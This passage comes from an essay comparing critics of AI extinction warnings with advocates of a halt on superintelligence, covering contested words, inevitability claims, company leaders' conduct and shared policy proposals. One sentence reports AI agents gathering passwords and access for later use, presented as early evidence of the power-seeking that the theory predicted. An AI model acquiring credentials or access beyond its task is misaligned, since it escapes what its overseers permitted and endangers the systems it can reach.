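The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she asked Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) argues that the word devalues human agency whether people use it with hope or with dread. Vallor writes that AGI once meant a machine with a mind like ours, but the target is now a machine that matches or outperforms us at a wide range of economically valuable tasks. She argues that people who accept this standard for "superhuman" may come to think of themselves as slow machines.

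Other words have changed in similar ways. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* notes that game-playing programs have reduced "play" to making legal moves to win, which leaves out most of what people enjoy about a game of cards with friends. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) finds that definitions of AGI present choices about values as technical matters. For example, a definition based on economic value does not count looking after one's own sick father.

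Vallor is right that "superhuman" is a careless word, but the danger doesn't depend on it. A machine without feelings or empathy could still take control. She agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in defence and critical infrastructure is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it better. Bengio could give the same warning without the word by naming the tasks at which a system outperforms people.

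O'Sullivan objects mainly to the word "inevitable". Since the middle of the last century, he argues, experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the date has kept moving back. A date five to 20 years away is near enough to justify huge investments now and far enough away to put off accountability. Investors provide money because AGI seems close, researchers join the funded companies, and governments hesitate to regulate their national champions. The prediction thus helps to make itself come true and gives authority to the people who made it.

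This is a strong objection to company leaders who say that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be them. It does not apply to people who want a halt, because they deny that superintelligence is inevitable and ask governments to prevent it. O'Sullivan also describes the early theory of superintelligence as "utterly disconnected from the actual development of AI systems", though he grants that it clarified questions of control. That description is now harder to defend, because seven months after his essay appeared, OpenAI's agents were gathering passwords and access for later use, a small example of what the theory had predicted.

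### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Some people warn of extinction against their own financial interest. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise technology companies freely. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones, although they would probably earn more if their employers kept growing. Such sacrifices show that people believe their own warnings, but the warnings could still be wrong. Academics are also not always disinterested, since Bengio and Krueger both founded nonprofits that need supporters.

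Leaders who warn of catastrophe and keep building are harder to understand. On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for new laws, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. But VandeHei and Allen note that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and the models were still growing more powerful.

This behaviour could mean that the leaders don't believe their own warnings, or that each would like everyone to stop but won't stop alone, as in the race between two countries that Roussel and colleagues modelled. Decisions that set a company back could help to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Such steps make it less likely that the leaders are only pretending to worry, but they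 are small for companies that say everyone's life may be at stake.

O'Sullivan draws a harsher lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman, and he returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's real concern was profit, not saving humanity. If he is right, people have less reason to trust the company's promises. They also have more reason to fear what it builds, because a company that sets its safeguards aside when they threaten profits is more likely to release something dangerous.

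### Where critics and advocates of a halt agree

Several critics who distrust talk of extinction want measures that people who fear it also want.

| What the critic proposes | A similar proposal from people who fear extinction |
|---|---|
| O'Sullivan: developers could have to demonstrate safety before deployment | Bengio: no training or release without proof of safety |
| O'Sullivan: international agreements could limit the most dangerous research | MIRI: an agreement that restricts research towards superintelligence |
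| Gebru and Torres: researchers should build AI for defined tasks, not AGI | The October 2025 statement: prohibit superintelligence but leave ordinary AI products alone |
| Sacks: product liability should discipline companies | Bengio: compulsory liability insurance |

Sacks shares much less with them than the others do, because he rejects any requirement to get approval before release. O'Sullivan, Gebru and Torres could support a halt whatever the probability of extinction, simply because they don't think a few companies should decide everyone's future.

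Their alliance with people who fear extinction would still leave a lot to argue about. O'Sullivan also wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them and communities to decide whether their police may use facial recognition, and a limit on large training runs would achieve neither.
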